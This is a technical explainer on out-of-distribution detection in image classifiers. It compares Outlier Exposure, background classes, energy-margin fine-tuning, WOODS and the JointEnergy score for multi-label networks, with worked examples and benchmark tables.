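Outlier Exposure leads to a different score. At an input x, its loss combines the true label frequencies p(k | x, in), with weight q, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − q. The cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals this weighted average:

p(k | x) = q(x) · p(k | x, in) + (1 − q(x)) / K

If m(x) is the largest of the true label frequencies, the MSP is then q(m − 1/K) + 1/K. It depends on whether the input looks like training data (q) and whether its class is clear (m). Here the weight λ does matter, because it applies only to the outliers. With Hendrycks and colleagues' value of 0.5, each outlier counts half as much as a training example, so q is the probability for a mixture with twice as much training data as outliers.

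A third approach adds a "background" class to the K ordinary ones and labels every outlier with it. The ideal probability is 1 − q for the background class and q · p(k | x, in) for each ordinary class k. As the score, a developer can use one minus the background probability, which gives q, or the largest ordinary-class probability, which gives q · m. The table compares the scores for four inputs to a ten-class classifier, with q computed for an equal mixture.

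| Input | q | m | Tuned free energy | Background class, q | Background class, q · m | Outlier Exposure, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 | 1.0 | −21.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.5 | −21.2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| I | 0.6 | 1.0 | −15.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.88 | −14.0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

H could be a familiar photograph that fits two classes equally well. The tuned energy ranks it level with G and above I, because the tuned energy does not depend on how ambiguous the class is. The product q · m and Outlier Exposure both rank I above H. They order H and J differently because Outlier Exposure subtracts 1/K from m, which gives the class probabilities slightly more influence.

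Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which Outlier Exposure fails completely. A classifier is trained to predict which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each country. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the network to predict 1/K for them too, so the MSP does not separate chips from the common side of a coin. The background probability separates them easily. By the theorem, a tuned energy would also separate them, since it would be low for both sides of the coin and high for the chips.

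When the unfamiliar inputs in deployment differ from the auxiliary outliers, q is less reliable and the class probabilities can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained background-class networks with OpenImages as the outliers. On the CIFAR-10 network, q accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images at the 95% threshold, and q · m accepted 55.2%. CIFAR-100 images probably look more like CIFAR-10 than like shrunken OpenImages photographs, which would give them a high q. On the CIFAR-100 network, q · m did worse than q alone on images of house numbers, accepting 37.1% of them compared with 11.6%.

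Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear best score overall, but recommend q · m as the safest choice when developers do not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect. An energy-tuned network could supply that score as well. At the optimum, its MSP is m, and its energy gives back q through

q = (m_out − E) / (m_out − m_in)

so a free energy of −21.2 corresponds to 16.2/18, or 0.9. Multiplying this by the MSP would lower the score of ambiguous familiar inputs, which the tuned energy alone accepts. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested such products with a background class and with a separate in-or-out output, but not with a tuned energy.

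## How much does energy-margin fine-tuning gain, and what does it cost?

Energy-margin fine-tuning detects unfamiliar inputs much better than an untuned classifier when those inputs resemble the auxiliary outliers. It clearly beat Outlier Exposure in the first tests, but the two performed about equally in a later retest. On near-OOD images in that retest, the tuned energy score did worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy by between zero and almost four percentage points.

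### The first results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers separately with energy margins and with Outlier Exposure, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. The FPR95 figures below are averages over the same six sets of unfamiliar images they used to test the untuned score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, test error | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
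| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 5.16% | 73.60% | 24.04% |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 5.32% | 58.10% | 24.30% |
| Energy-margin fine-tuning | 3.32% | 4.87% | 47.55% | 24.58% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from simply training on outliers. Outlier Exposure cuts the FPR95 by 24.5 points, and energy margins cut it by another 5.2. On CIFAR-100, energy margins lead Outlier Exposure by 10.6 points, but the lead is uneven, as the next table shows. The table also includes the Mahalanobis score, which needs no fine-tuning of the network.

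| Unfamiliar images (CIFAR-100 classifier) | Energy, untuned | Outlier Exposure | Energy, tuned | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 65.9% | 29.0% | 57.5% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.1% | 57.0% | 39.4% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 57.9% | 51.2% | 88.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 21.9% | 16.0% | 91.2% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 79.5% | 69.4% | 64.8% | 21.2% |
| iSUN | 81.0% | 72.4% | 67.2% | 26.1% |

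The house-number images account for 6.2 of the 10.6 points. On each of the other five sets, energy margins lead by 4 to 7 points. The tuned network still accepts about two thirds of the iSUN and shrunken LSUN images. The Mahalanobis score rejects most of those images but fails badly on Places365 and the cropped LSUN images.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed. They averaged the detection figures over ten random batches of test images, which reduces the variation from the choice of images but not from training. A lead of 4 or 5 points on one dataset might therefore shrink or disappear with another seed. The changes in test error are even smaller. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned model misclassified 54 more of the 10,000 test images, and the paper gives the CIFAR-10 error as 4.87% in one place and 4.98% in another.

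### A retest with other outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenImages photographs as the outliers. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on seven sets of unfamiliar images: house numbers, LSUN classrooms, uniform noise, smoothed noise, CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images and celebrity faces. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they replaced CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 and left out the faces, because "man" and "woman" are CIFAR-100 classes. The table includes the background-class network from the previous section with its two scores, where q is the probability that an input is familiar and m is the probability of its most likely class.

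| Network and score | CIFAR-10, mean FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.01% | 95.16% | 67.57% | 77.16% |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 15.20% | 95.06% | 35.03% | 77.19% |
| Background class, q | 18.83% | 95.21% | 31.14% | 77.61% |
| Background class, q · m | 16.52% | 95.21% | 33.32% | 77.61% |
| Energy-margin fine-tuning | 18.59% | 94.13% | 35.91% | 73.47% |

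All the networks trained with outliers detect far more outliers than the ordinary classifier. Energy-margin fine-tuning no longer beats Outlier Exposure on either data set, and it is the only method here that clearly lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network's accuracy falls by 3.7 points, or 369 of 10,000 test images.

The means also hide a split between easy and hard sets. The tuned energy accepted no classrooms and no uniform noise, and less than 0.5% of the smoothed noise and faces. On the sets closest to the training data, it did worse than the ordinary classifier's MSP:

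| Training data | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, tuned energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, tuned energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 65.60% | 89.6% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 53.98% | 91.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.55% | 92.76% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 77.43% | 82.80% | 77.8% | 70.3% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning hurts AUROC on the two near sets much more than it hurts FPR95. These losses cancel most of the gains on the other sets, so average AUROC over all seven rises only from 91.9% to 93.2%. A developer who expects inputs like those in the near sets would have done better not to fine-tune the classifier.

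### Does the shorter training explain the retest?

The methods received different amounts of training in the retest. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the Outlier Exposure and background-class networks with outliers for 100 epochs. For energy, they took the finished ordinary classifier and fine-tuned it for 10 epochs, as in the original recipe. They describe the schedule as the same for all methods in the caption of their results table, but they specify the 10 epochs in their account of the experiment. With 256 outliers in each batch, a network sees about a million outliers in 10 epochs, at most a ninth of OpenImages, and about ten million in 100 epochs.

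The retest therefore compares published recipes rather than losses under equal training, so it may understate what energy margins could achieve. But two other results suggest that the short schedule did not cause the failure on near-OOD images.

After 100 epochs, the background probability also fails to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. It accepted 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images on the CIFAR-10 network and 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images on the CIFAR-100 network. Both figures are worse than those for the tuned energy, which at its optimum ranks inputs by the same q. If q is misleading for these images, more training will not help.

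The other comes from a test in which Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. They compared the networks that Liu and colleagues had published, which had 10 epochs of fine-tuning, with Outlier Exposure networks trained on the full schedule. With these outliers, the two methods performed about equally. The mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 9.0% for energy and 8.3% for Outlier Exposure, and on CIFAR-100 it was 33.0% for energy and 34.9% for Outlier Exposure.

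In this second test, the published Outlier Exposure networks accepted 2.0% of house numbers on CIFAR-10 and 34.4% on CIFAR-100. The versions that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned for 10 epochs accepted 4.4% and 65.9%. Part of energy's original lead therefore probably came from giving Outlier Exposure an unsuitably short schedule.

The drop in accuracy is harder to explain. OpenImages alone did not cause it, since the background-class networks trained on the same outliers and became slightly more accurate. The short schedule alone did not cause it either, since the energy network that Liu and colleagues published for CIFAR-100 was 75.7% accurate in the retest, close to the 76.0% of an ordinary classifier. In theory, the optimal network satisfies the margins without changing any class probability, so the drop must arise before training reaches that optimum. One possible cause is the margins,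 which Liu and colleagues chose for networks trained differently from the OpenImages ones.

### Why the outliers have to resemble the test inputs

The tuned energy estimates how much more likely an input is under the training data than under the outliers. If an unfamiliar input resembles neither, the network extends that comparison to it from whatever features separated the two groups in training. The two sets of outliers lead to very different results on the same test images:

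| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifiers, MSP (two networks) | Tuned with OpenImages | Tuned with Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4%, 62.9% | 65.6% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9%, 48.3% | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6%, 82.0% | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5%, 84.3% | 39.5% | 20.6% |

CIFAR is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Outliers from that collection therefore share the size, framing and processing of the training images and differ mainly in what they depict, so a network must learn something about content to separate the two groups. With shrunken OpenImages photographs as outliers, a network may rely partly on differences in framing or processing.

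Suppose the object fills the frame in 80% of the training images but only 20% of the outliers, and the network uses only this feature to tell them apart. An unfamiliar CIFAR-100 image whose object fills the frame then has a q of 0.8. With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, its optimal free energy is −19.4, the same as that of a training image with the same framing. The loss does not push the network to also use the object's identity.

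Small differences in image processing can have the same effect. When Bitterwolf and colleagues resized the outliers with a different interpolation method from the training images, the in-or-out discriminator reached 100% accuracy in training but learned nothing that carried over to other unfamiliar images. Outliers collected for this method therefore need exactly the same processing as the training images, and a low training loss doesn't prove that the method worked.

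A network trained on one narrow kind of outlier can fail to reject others. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to separate its own images from house numbers. It rejected every house number in the test set but accepted, on average, 73.0% of the images in seven other sets. It accepted 85.2% of the OpenImages photographs, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary classifier's MSP. They did not run this test with energy margins, but the discriminator estimates the same q.

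Li and colleagues obtained a similar result with classes chosen by hand. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. The outlier class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class. They argue that an extra class for "anything else" works only if its examples are representative of what the system will meet, and in applications such as autonomous driving the unfamiliar objects differ every time.

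### Accuracy when familiar images change

A classifier in use also receives familiar objects under new conditions, such as noisy photographs or scans from a different hospital, and usually we want it to still classify them correctly. Li and colleagues tested how Outlier Exposure affects this ability, using their CIFAR-10 network trained with TIN-597 outliers. Its accuracy on changed images of the ten classes was more than 10% lower than that of the same network with standard training, and its accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. They attribute the loss to training a model to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs.

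The optimal predictions explain why this could happen, and why energy margins might be less harmful. For example, a ten-class network might represent a very noisy photograph of a cat as much closer to the outliers than to its training data, with q = 0.05. Outlier Exposure mixes the true label with the uniform distribution, so the best prediction is 0.145 for "cat" and 0.095 for each other class. Because "cat" leads by only 0.05, a small error in the network can change the predicted class.

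Energy margins leave the class probabilities at their usual values and express uncertainty through the free energy, which would be −5.9 here. The classifier still predicts "cat" with full confidence, but the system abstains because the rule from the previous section accepts only energies below −6.8. The resulting errors would be unnecessary abstentions on familiar objects instead of wrong labels.

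Li and colleagues tested only Outlier Exposure, so this advantage remains a prediction. The OpenImages retest is evidence against it, since the energy network lost 3.7 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and the Outlier Exposure network lost none.

### A recent test on plant diseases

The CIFAR tests use small images and large collections of outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied the same methods to an apple-leaf disease classifier, using 8,527 training photographs and only 1,600 outliers. The outliers came from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K mislabel them with high confidence.

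| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC: cars | AUROC: textures | AUROC: flowers | FPR95: cars | FPR95: textures | FPR95: flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MSP | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Energy score, untuned | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 99.5% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy-margin fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
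| Extra outlier class | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Energy margins beat Outlier Exposure on all three sets, by far the most on flowers, but reduce accuracy by 1.1 points. The study set m_in to the median free energy of the validation leaves and m_out to that of the validation outliers, both measured before fine-tuning, rather than reusing the CIFAR margins. Half of the leaves and half of the outliers therefore satisfied their margins at the start, so the penalty acted only on the other half. Choosing margins this way takes less compute than a search and adapts to the size of the network's logits.

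The extra outlier class did better still. It used the same 1,600 outliers as energy fine-tuning but was trained differently, starting from the ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier and giving each class its own yes-or-no output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats it as an approximate upper bound because developers rarely have labelled outliers from the start. For a developer who already has outliers and can retrain, this result favours the extra class.

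All three test sets contain things that are not apple leaves, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise apple leaves in general. The study did not test a leaf disease missing from the training classes, which is the case that matters most to a grower. The baseline on flowers is also uncertain, because the table gives MSP an AUROC of 0.415 while the text gives 0.58, almost exactly the result of reversing the score (1 − 0.415 = 0.585). Fine-tuning therefore gains about 0.54 on flowers by the table's figure and 0.37 by the text's.

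Fine-tuning changed the network's features as well as its energy score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used each test image's distance from its five nearest training images in feature space to separate flowers from leaves. The AUROC was 0.81 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards, slightly better than that of the fine-tuned energy score. The original classifier's features thus already held much of the information that its softmax output did not reflect.

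When the learning rate was too high, the energies violated the margins immediately and no gap formed between leaves and outliers. Outlier Exposure trained from scratch did not converge stably on a data set of this size. Starting from the trained classifier, with a low learning rate and a warm-up period for classification, solved the problem.

### Replacing the collected outliers

Several later methods try to avoid needing a large, clean and well-matched set of outliers. VOS, by Du and colleagues, generates outliers by sampling from the edges of each class's features. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), related methods drop the assumption that the features follow a particular distribution, or create outliers by mixing an image with rotated copies of itself.

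Synthetic outliers cannot differ from the training data in resizing or image quality, so they avoid the processing problem, but they are limited by what the network has already learned. In the earlier example, where the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, outliers sampled from the edges of the cat class would teach the network to reject odd-looking cats, but most dogs would remain in the middle of the cat class.

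Other methods still use real outliers but train on the ones the network finds hardest. NTOM, by Chen and colleagues, puts these in a background class. In the retest with 80 Million Tiny Images, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that NTOM had the lowest mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100, 32.6%, just below energy's 33.0%. It did worse on near-OOD images from CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 62.4%, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary classifier's MSP and 77.4% for the tuned energy.

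### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

A deployed classifier receives unfamiliar inputs in normal use, but they are unlabelled and mixed with familiar ones. WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) trains on such a mixture. It minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts as familiar, while rejecting at most a share α of known familiar images and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

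The constraint on familiar images makes this work. Suppose that half of the mixture is familiar and the detector has to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The share of the mixture it accepts is then at least

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × FPR95

The first term is fixed at 47.5%, so the detector can lower the total only by accepting fewer unfamiliar inputs. This requires no labels showing which inputs are unfamiliar. The argument assumes that the familiar inputs in the mixture follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. If conditions have changed, the detector can also lower the total by rejecting familiar objects that look different from the labelled ones.

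*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested WOODS on a mixture of 1,505 unlabelled leaves and the same 1,600 outliers. WOODS had an AUROC of 0.777 on cars, 0.874 on textures and 0.762 on flowers, well above the untuned classifier but below energy-margin fine-tuning on all three. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.916, the lowest of any method in the study. The missing labels therefore lowered AUROC by about 7 to 19 points in this test.

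The method was also hard to train. It enforces the constraints through penalty weights that grow whenever the network violates them. In the first attempts, one weight grew past 20 and the loss on the mixture outweighed the other loss terms. Validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the free energy of familiar images rose from −8 towards 0. To prevent this, the learning rate of the penalty terms was cut from 0.1 to 0.001, α was raised from 0.05 to 0.1, and the weights were capped at 5.

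SCONE, a 2023 extension by Bai and colleagues, addresses familiar objects under new conditions. It adds altered images of the known classes to the mixture and uses an energy margin to keep the detector from rejecting them. The plant-disease study already distorted the leaves so strongly in training that further changes would have made them unrecognisable, so it left SCONE out.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses energy to sort the unlabelled mixture rather than to train on it. Energy has no fixed scale, so the method sets its two thresholds from quantiles of the labelled images' energy scores after a few warm-up epochs. Suppose the thresholds are 6 and 12. An unlabelled image with a score of 13 joins the training data under its predicted class, one with a score of 5 is treated as an outlier, and one with a score of 9 is left out for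 that epoch. Earlier methods clustered the images and sorted every image as familiar or unfamiliar, which introduced many errors into training while the features were still poor.

The method trains on the selected outliers with the Outlier Exposure loss rather than an energy margin. Another loss draws images of the same class together in feature space and treats all the outliers as one additional class. The network is then retrained on the final selection, because the high learning rate in the early epochs lets few familiar pictures through. The reported results are state of the art on two benchmarks built for such mixtures. However, sorting by energy keeps the weakness of the untuned score, since an unfamiliar picture with a high score enters training as a confirmed example of the wrong class.

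## How is the energy score computed when an input can have several labels?

When an input can have several labels, each label gets its own energy score, and the input's score is their sum. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) proposed this sum in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* and called it JointEnergy. If the classifier's probabilities are right and the labels are independent given the input, JointEnergy is minus the logarithm of the probability that no known label applies. It therefore measures how likely it is that at least one known label applies, not how common the input is.

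### One yes-or-no output per label

A photograph can show a dog, a chair and a person, and a chest scan can show several abnormalities. A multi-label classifier answers a separate yes-or-no question for each label. The network still produces K logits, but the sigmoid function converts each one to a probability on its own:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (1 + exp(f_k))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. The probabilities need not add up to 1. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, adds −log p_k for every label k that applies and −log(1 − p_k) for every label k that does not.

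The maximum softmax probability (MSP) works poorly for a multi-label classifier because softmax makes the label probabilities sum to 1, even when several labels apply. Suppose a familiar photograph has four of twenty labels, each with a logit of 4, and the other sixteen logits are −4. The four labels split the probability, so the MSP is only 0.25. An unfamiliar image with one logit of 0 and nineteen of −4 has a higher MSP, 0.74, although the sigmoid probability of its best label is only 50%. The largest sigmoid probability, which ranks inputs in the same order as the max-logit score, avoids this problem but uses only one label.

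### Why Wang and colleagues sum over the labels

A yes-or-no output is a softmax over two logits, 0 for "no" and f_k for "yes". Its energy score is log(exp(0) + exp(f_k)), so the sum over all labels is

JointEnergy(x) = Σ_k log(1 + exp(f_k(x)))

A label with a logit of 5 adds 5.007 to the sum, and one with a logit of −5 adds 0.007, so labels that clearly do not apply hardly affect it. Summing the raw logits works much worse, because the many negative logits of absent labels outweigh the few positive ones.

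Wang and colleagues argue that several strong labels are better evidence of familiarity than one, and that a maximum throws this evidence away. They compare a photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person with an unfamiliar image for which only "bird" responded strongly. The largest value for a single label was 1.63 for the familiar photograph and 2.14 for the unfamiliar image, so the maximum ranks them wrongly. The sums were 3.23 and 2.19, which is the right order. (The paper calls 1.63 and 2.14 max-logit scores. They are probably label energies, since a logit of 2.14 would by itself add 2.25 to the sum, more than the reported total.)

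### The probability that no label applies

Since 1 − p_k = 1/(1 + exp(f_k)), each term of the sum is

log(1 + exp(f_k)) = −log(1 − p_k)

and the whole score is −log Π_k (1 − p_k). If the labels are independent given the input, the product is the probability that none of them applies. With label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 2.30 + 0.11 = 2.41, and the probability that neither label applies is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whose negative logarithm is also 2.41. For the two images above, the scores of 3.23 and 2.19 correspond to probabilities of about 4% and 11%.

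JointEnergy is also the ordinary energy score of a larger classifier that has one class for every possible set of labels. Multiplying out the product of the terms 1 + exp(f_k) gives one term per set, and a set's logit is the sum of its members' logits. For example, two labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have logits 2.20 and −2.20. The four possible sets are the empty set, the first label alone, the second label alone, and both labels, with logits 0, 2.20, −2.20 and 0.

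| Labels that apply | Logit of the set | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Only the first | 2.20 | 9.00 | 0.81 |
| Only the second | −2.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and the logarithm of that sum is 2.41. A classifier with 80 labels corresponds to a softmax classifier with 2^80 classes, one for each possible set of labels, in which the empty set always has a logit of 0.

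JointEnergy is the optimal probabilistic score, but it assumes that labels are independent and does not exploit dependencies between them, although people had first believed that it did. This result comes from *A Theoretical Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Classification* (Zhang and Taneva-Popova, 2023), as reported in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

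Labels that tend to occur together can therefore inflate the score. Suppose "chair" and "dining table" each have a probability of 0.5 for some image and always appear together. The probability that neither applies is 0.5, but JointEnergy calculates it as 0.25 and gives a score of 1.39. An image with only one plausible label, with probability 0.7, scores 1.20, although it is more likely to show a known object.

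Many low-probability labels can also add up to a high score. Eighty labels with a probability of 0.02 each give a score of 1.62, about the same as one label with a probability of 0.8. Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, show examples of unfamiliar images that JointEnergy wrongly accepted. Most of these images activated more than one label, although each had only one true label. They suggest that shared features, such as animal shapes or backgrounds of sky and grass, cause these activations.

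### Does JointEnergy follow the density of the inputs?

Wang and colleagues also interpret JointEnergy as a likelihood. They assume that the density of inputs with label k is proportional to 1 + exp(f_k). With independent labels, Bayes' rule then turns the score into

log p(x | all K labels apply) + (K − 1) · log p(x) + constant

They argue that the second term helps detection because it reflects the density of the data. Salehi and colleagues repeat this interpretation in their survey.

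The assumption is hard to defend. In an energy-based model, 1 + exp(f_k) is the total for "yes" and "no" together, so it corresponds to the density of all inputs. The density of inputs with label k would be proportional to exp(f_k) alone. If we accept the assumption anyway and divide by the probability p_k, as Bayes' rule requires, we get

p(x) ∝ exp(f_k) + 2 + exp(−f_k)

This expression has the same value for logits of 6 and −6, so an image that certainly shows a dog would be as common as one that certainly does not. Each of the K labels would also imply its own density, and these densities need not agree. The first term is odd too, because on a data set with 80 categories it describes images that contain all 80.

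Training fixes the score, because adding a constant to every logit changes yes-or-no probabilities, whereas it leaves softmax probabilities the same. As with softmax, the expected loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true label frequencies, and at that optimum JointEnergy depends only on those frequencies. Suppose two kinds of photograph each show a dog with probability 0.99 and never show anything else that has a label. Both kinds score 4.6, even if one is a thousand times more common.

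If every training image has at least one label, however, the network never trains on an image with none of the labels. Its JointEnergy score on an unfamiliar image then depends on how it extrapolates, so researchers have to test whether the score is low for such images.

### Results on three image collections

Wang and colleagues took DenseNets pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained them on PASCAL-VOC (20 labels), MS-COCO (80 labels) and NUS-WIDE (81 labels). For PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, the unfamiliar images came from 20 classes of the larger ImageNet, including dolphins, croissants and sunflowers. NUS-WIDE has broad labels such as "animal" and "flowers", so they used a different set of 20 classes for it. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95).

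| Score | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9% | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Max-logit score | 43.5% | 45.1% | 56.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.9% | 41.7% | 62.7% |
| Sum of logits | 95.5% | 87.2% | 96.5% |
| Sum of probabilities | 45.0% | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| JointEnergy | 33.5% | 41.0% | 49.0% |

JointEnergy beat the max-logit score by 4 to 10 points on all three collections. ODIN, adapted to yes-or-no outputs, had the same FPR95 as the max-logit score. Two general-purpose outlier detectors, Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images in every case.

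The sum of probabilities is the expected number of labels. On PASCAL-VOC, it had a lower FPR95 than JointEnergy but also a lower AUROC, 86.5% against 91.1%. The two sums differ mainly for confident labels. Raising a label's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 adds 0.1 to the sum of probabilities but 4.6 to JointEnergy.

Summing the energies of a few labels gives most of the gain. MS-COCO images have about three labels on average, and summing the three largest label energies reduced FPR95 from 43.5% to 37.9%. Summing the largest ten reduced it to 34.4%, and summing all 80 reduced it to 33.5%.

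JointEnergy also outperforms the max-logit score on other networks. Each cell below gives the FPR95 for the max-logit score, then for JointEnergy, on the same kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Network | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (Wang and colleagues) | 43.5 → 33.5 | 45.1 → 41.0 | 56.5 → 49.0 |
| ResNet-101 (Wang and colleagues) | 34.5 → 31.5 | 36.3 → 32.0 | 58.1 → 50.3 |
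| ResNet-101, evidential (Aguilar and colleagues) | 49.3 → 38.8 | 48.3 → 41.8 | 52.1 → 46.3 |

Aguilar and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs. Their network computes evidence for and against each label and derives p_k from the ratio, not from a sigmoid, so JointEnergy does not equal −log Π(1 − p_k) there. It still beat the max-logit score. Their own score, which sums both kinds of evidence over the labels, slightly outperformed JointEnergy, by 1.5 points on PASCAL-VOC, 1.6 on MS-COCO and 0.1 on NUS-WIDE.

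Some of the other reported gains are smaller than they look. Mei and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input, to the early layers of a PASCAL-VOC classifier. They report that this reduced JointEnergy's FPR95 on textures from 10.9% to 5.0%. But the 10.9% matches Wang and colleagues' figure for a different training run. Mei and colleagues' own network had an FPR95 of 6.2% without spectral normalisation, so the technique lowered it by about one point.

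Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EDGE*, compared JointEnergy with the ordinary energy score of the same logits. On an MS-COCO classifier, the ordinary score accepted 9.1% of textures and 27.5% of the scene photographs in iSUN, while JointEnergy accepted 7.2% and 26.1%, and the max-logit score accepted 11.2% and 29.8%. ViM, which also uses the features, accepted the fewest textures of the four (5.8%) but the most iSUN photographs (36.4%). The way the logits are combined therefore mattered less here than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

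### Rare labels and training on outliers

Sun and colleagues found that JointEnergy often rejects familiar images whose labels are all rare in the training data. The classifier learns these labels less well and gives them low logits, so the images look as if they contain nothing known. When the researchers removed images with common labels from the test, FPR95 and AUROC both got worse.

Losses designed for rare labels did not improve out-of-distribution detection. With textures as the unfamiliar inputs, a PASCAL-VOC classifier trained with ordinary binary cross-entropy had an FPR95 of 4.5%, while classifiers trained with three such losses had 32.1%, 32.1% and 86.9%. All of them recognised the known labels about equally well. A possible reason is that these losses put less weight on labels that clearly do not apply, so the probabilities of those labels stay higher. If 80 absent labels each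 have a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01, JointEnergy rises by 7.6 even though the image contains nothing known.

Multi-label training can use auxiliary outliers directly because every label is negative for an outlier. The binary cross-entropy on an outlier image is the average of −log(1 − p_k) over the K labels, which equals JointEnergy divided by K. Minimizing this loss therefore lowers the score on outliers without a special energy term. Sun and colleagues add a margin loss that also pushes the lowest scores among familiar images above those of the outliers.

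With both losses, JointEnergy's FPR95 on the MS-COCO classifier fell from 7.2% to 3.1% on textures and from 26.1% to 18.5% on iSUN. Mean average precision, which measures how well the network recognises known labels, hardly changed (73.8% to 73.5%), but it fell to 68.2% with the outlier loss alone. Outlier Exposure and energy-margin fine-tuning, both designed for softmax classifiers, raised JointEnergy's FPR95 on textures to 60.3% and 38.6% respectively, much worse than using no outliers.

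### Images with no known object, or with an unknown one

Wang and colleagues count an image as out-of-distribution if it contains none of the known labels. This definition fits the score but differs from the usual meaning, "unlike the training data". For example, a traffic camera may often photograph an empty road, where the right answer is "no" to every label. If the classifier gives each of 20 labels a probability of 0.01, JointEnergy is only 0.2. A system that abstains on low scores would reject the image because the classifier correctly gave every label a low probability.

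The problem is worse in medicine, where a healthy patient's scan may have no abnormality to label. If more than 5% of familiar scans are like this, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scans must accept some of their low scores, and many unfamiliar inputs will pass too. Wang and colleagues left out the untagged images in NUS-WIDE, so the published results on that dataset do not cover this case. One remedy would be to add a "nothing found" label, so that every familiar input has at least one label.

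JointEnergy also misses an unfamiliar object next to a known one. If the classifier recognises a car with a probability of 0.99, the score is at least 4.6 whatever else is in the picture, because every other label adds a positive amount. An unknown animal on the road can lower the score only by weakening the evidence for the car. Although a driver would want to know about the animal, ignoring it is correct under Wang and colleagues' definition, which *YolOOD* (2022), a detector for multi-label images, also uses.

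*CMOOD* (2024) argues that new combinations of known concepts can also count as out-of-distribution. JointEnergy gives such combinations especially high scores, which mark them as familiar. An image of a boat in a living room, with "boat" and "sofa" each predicted at a probability of 0.99, scores 9.2, twice the score for either object alone.

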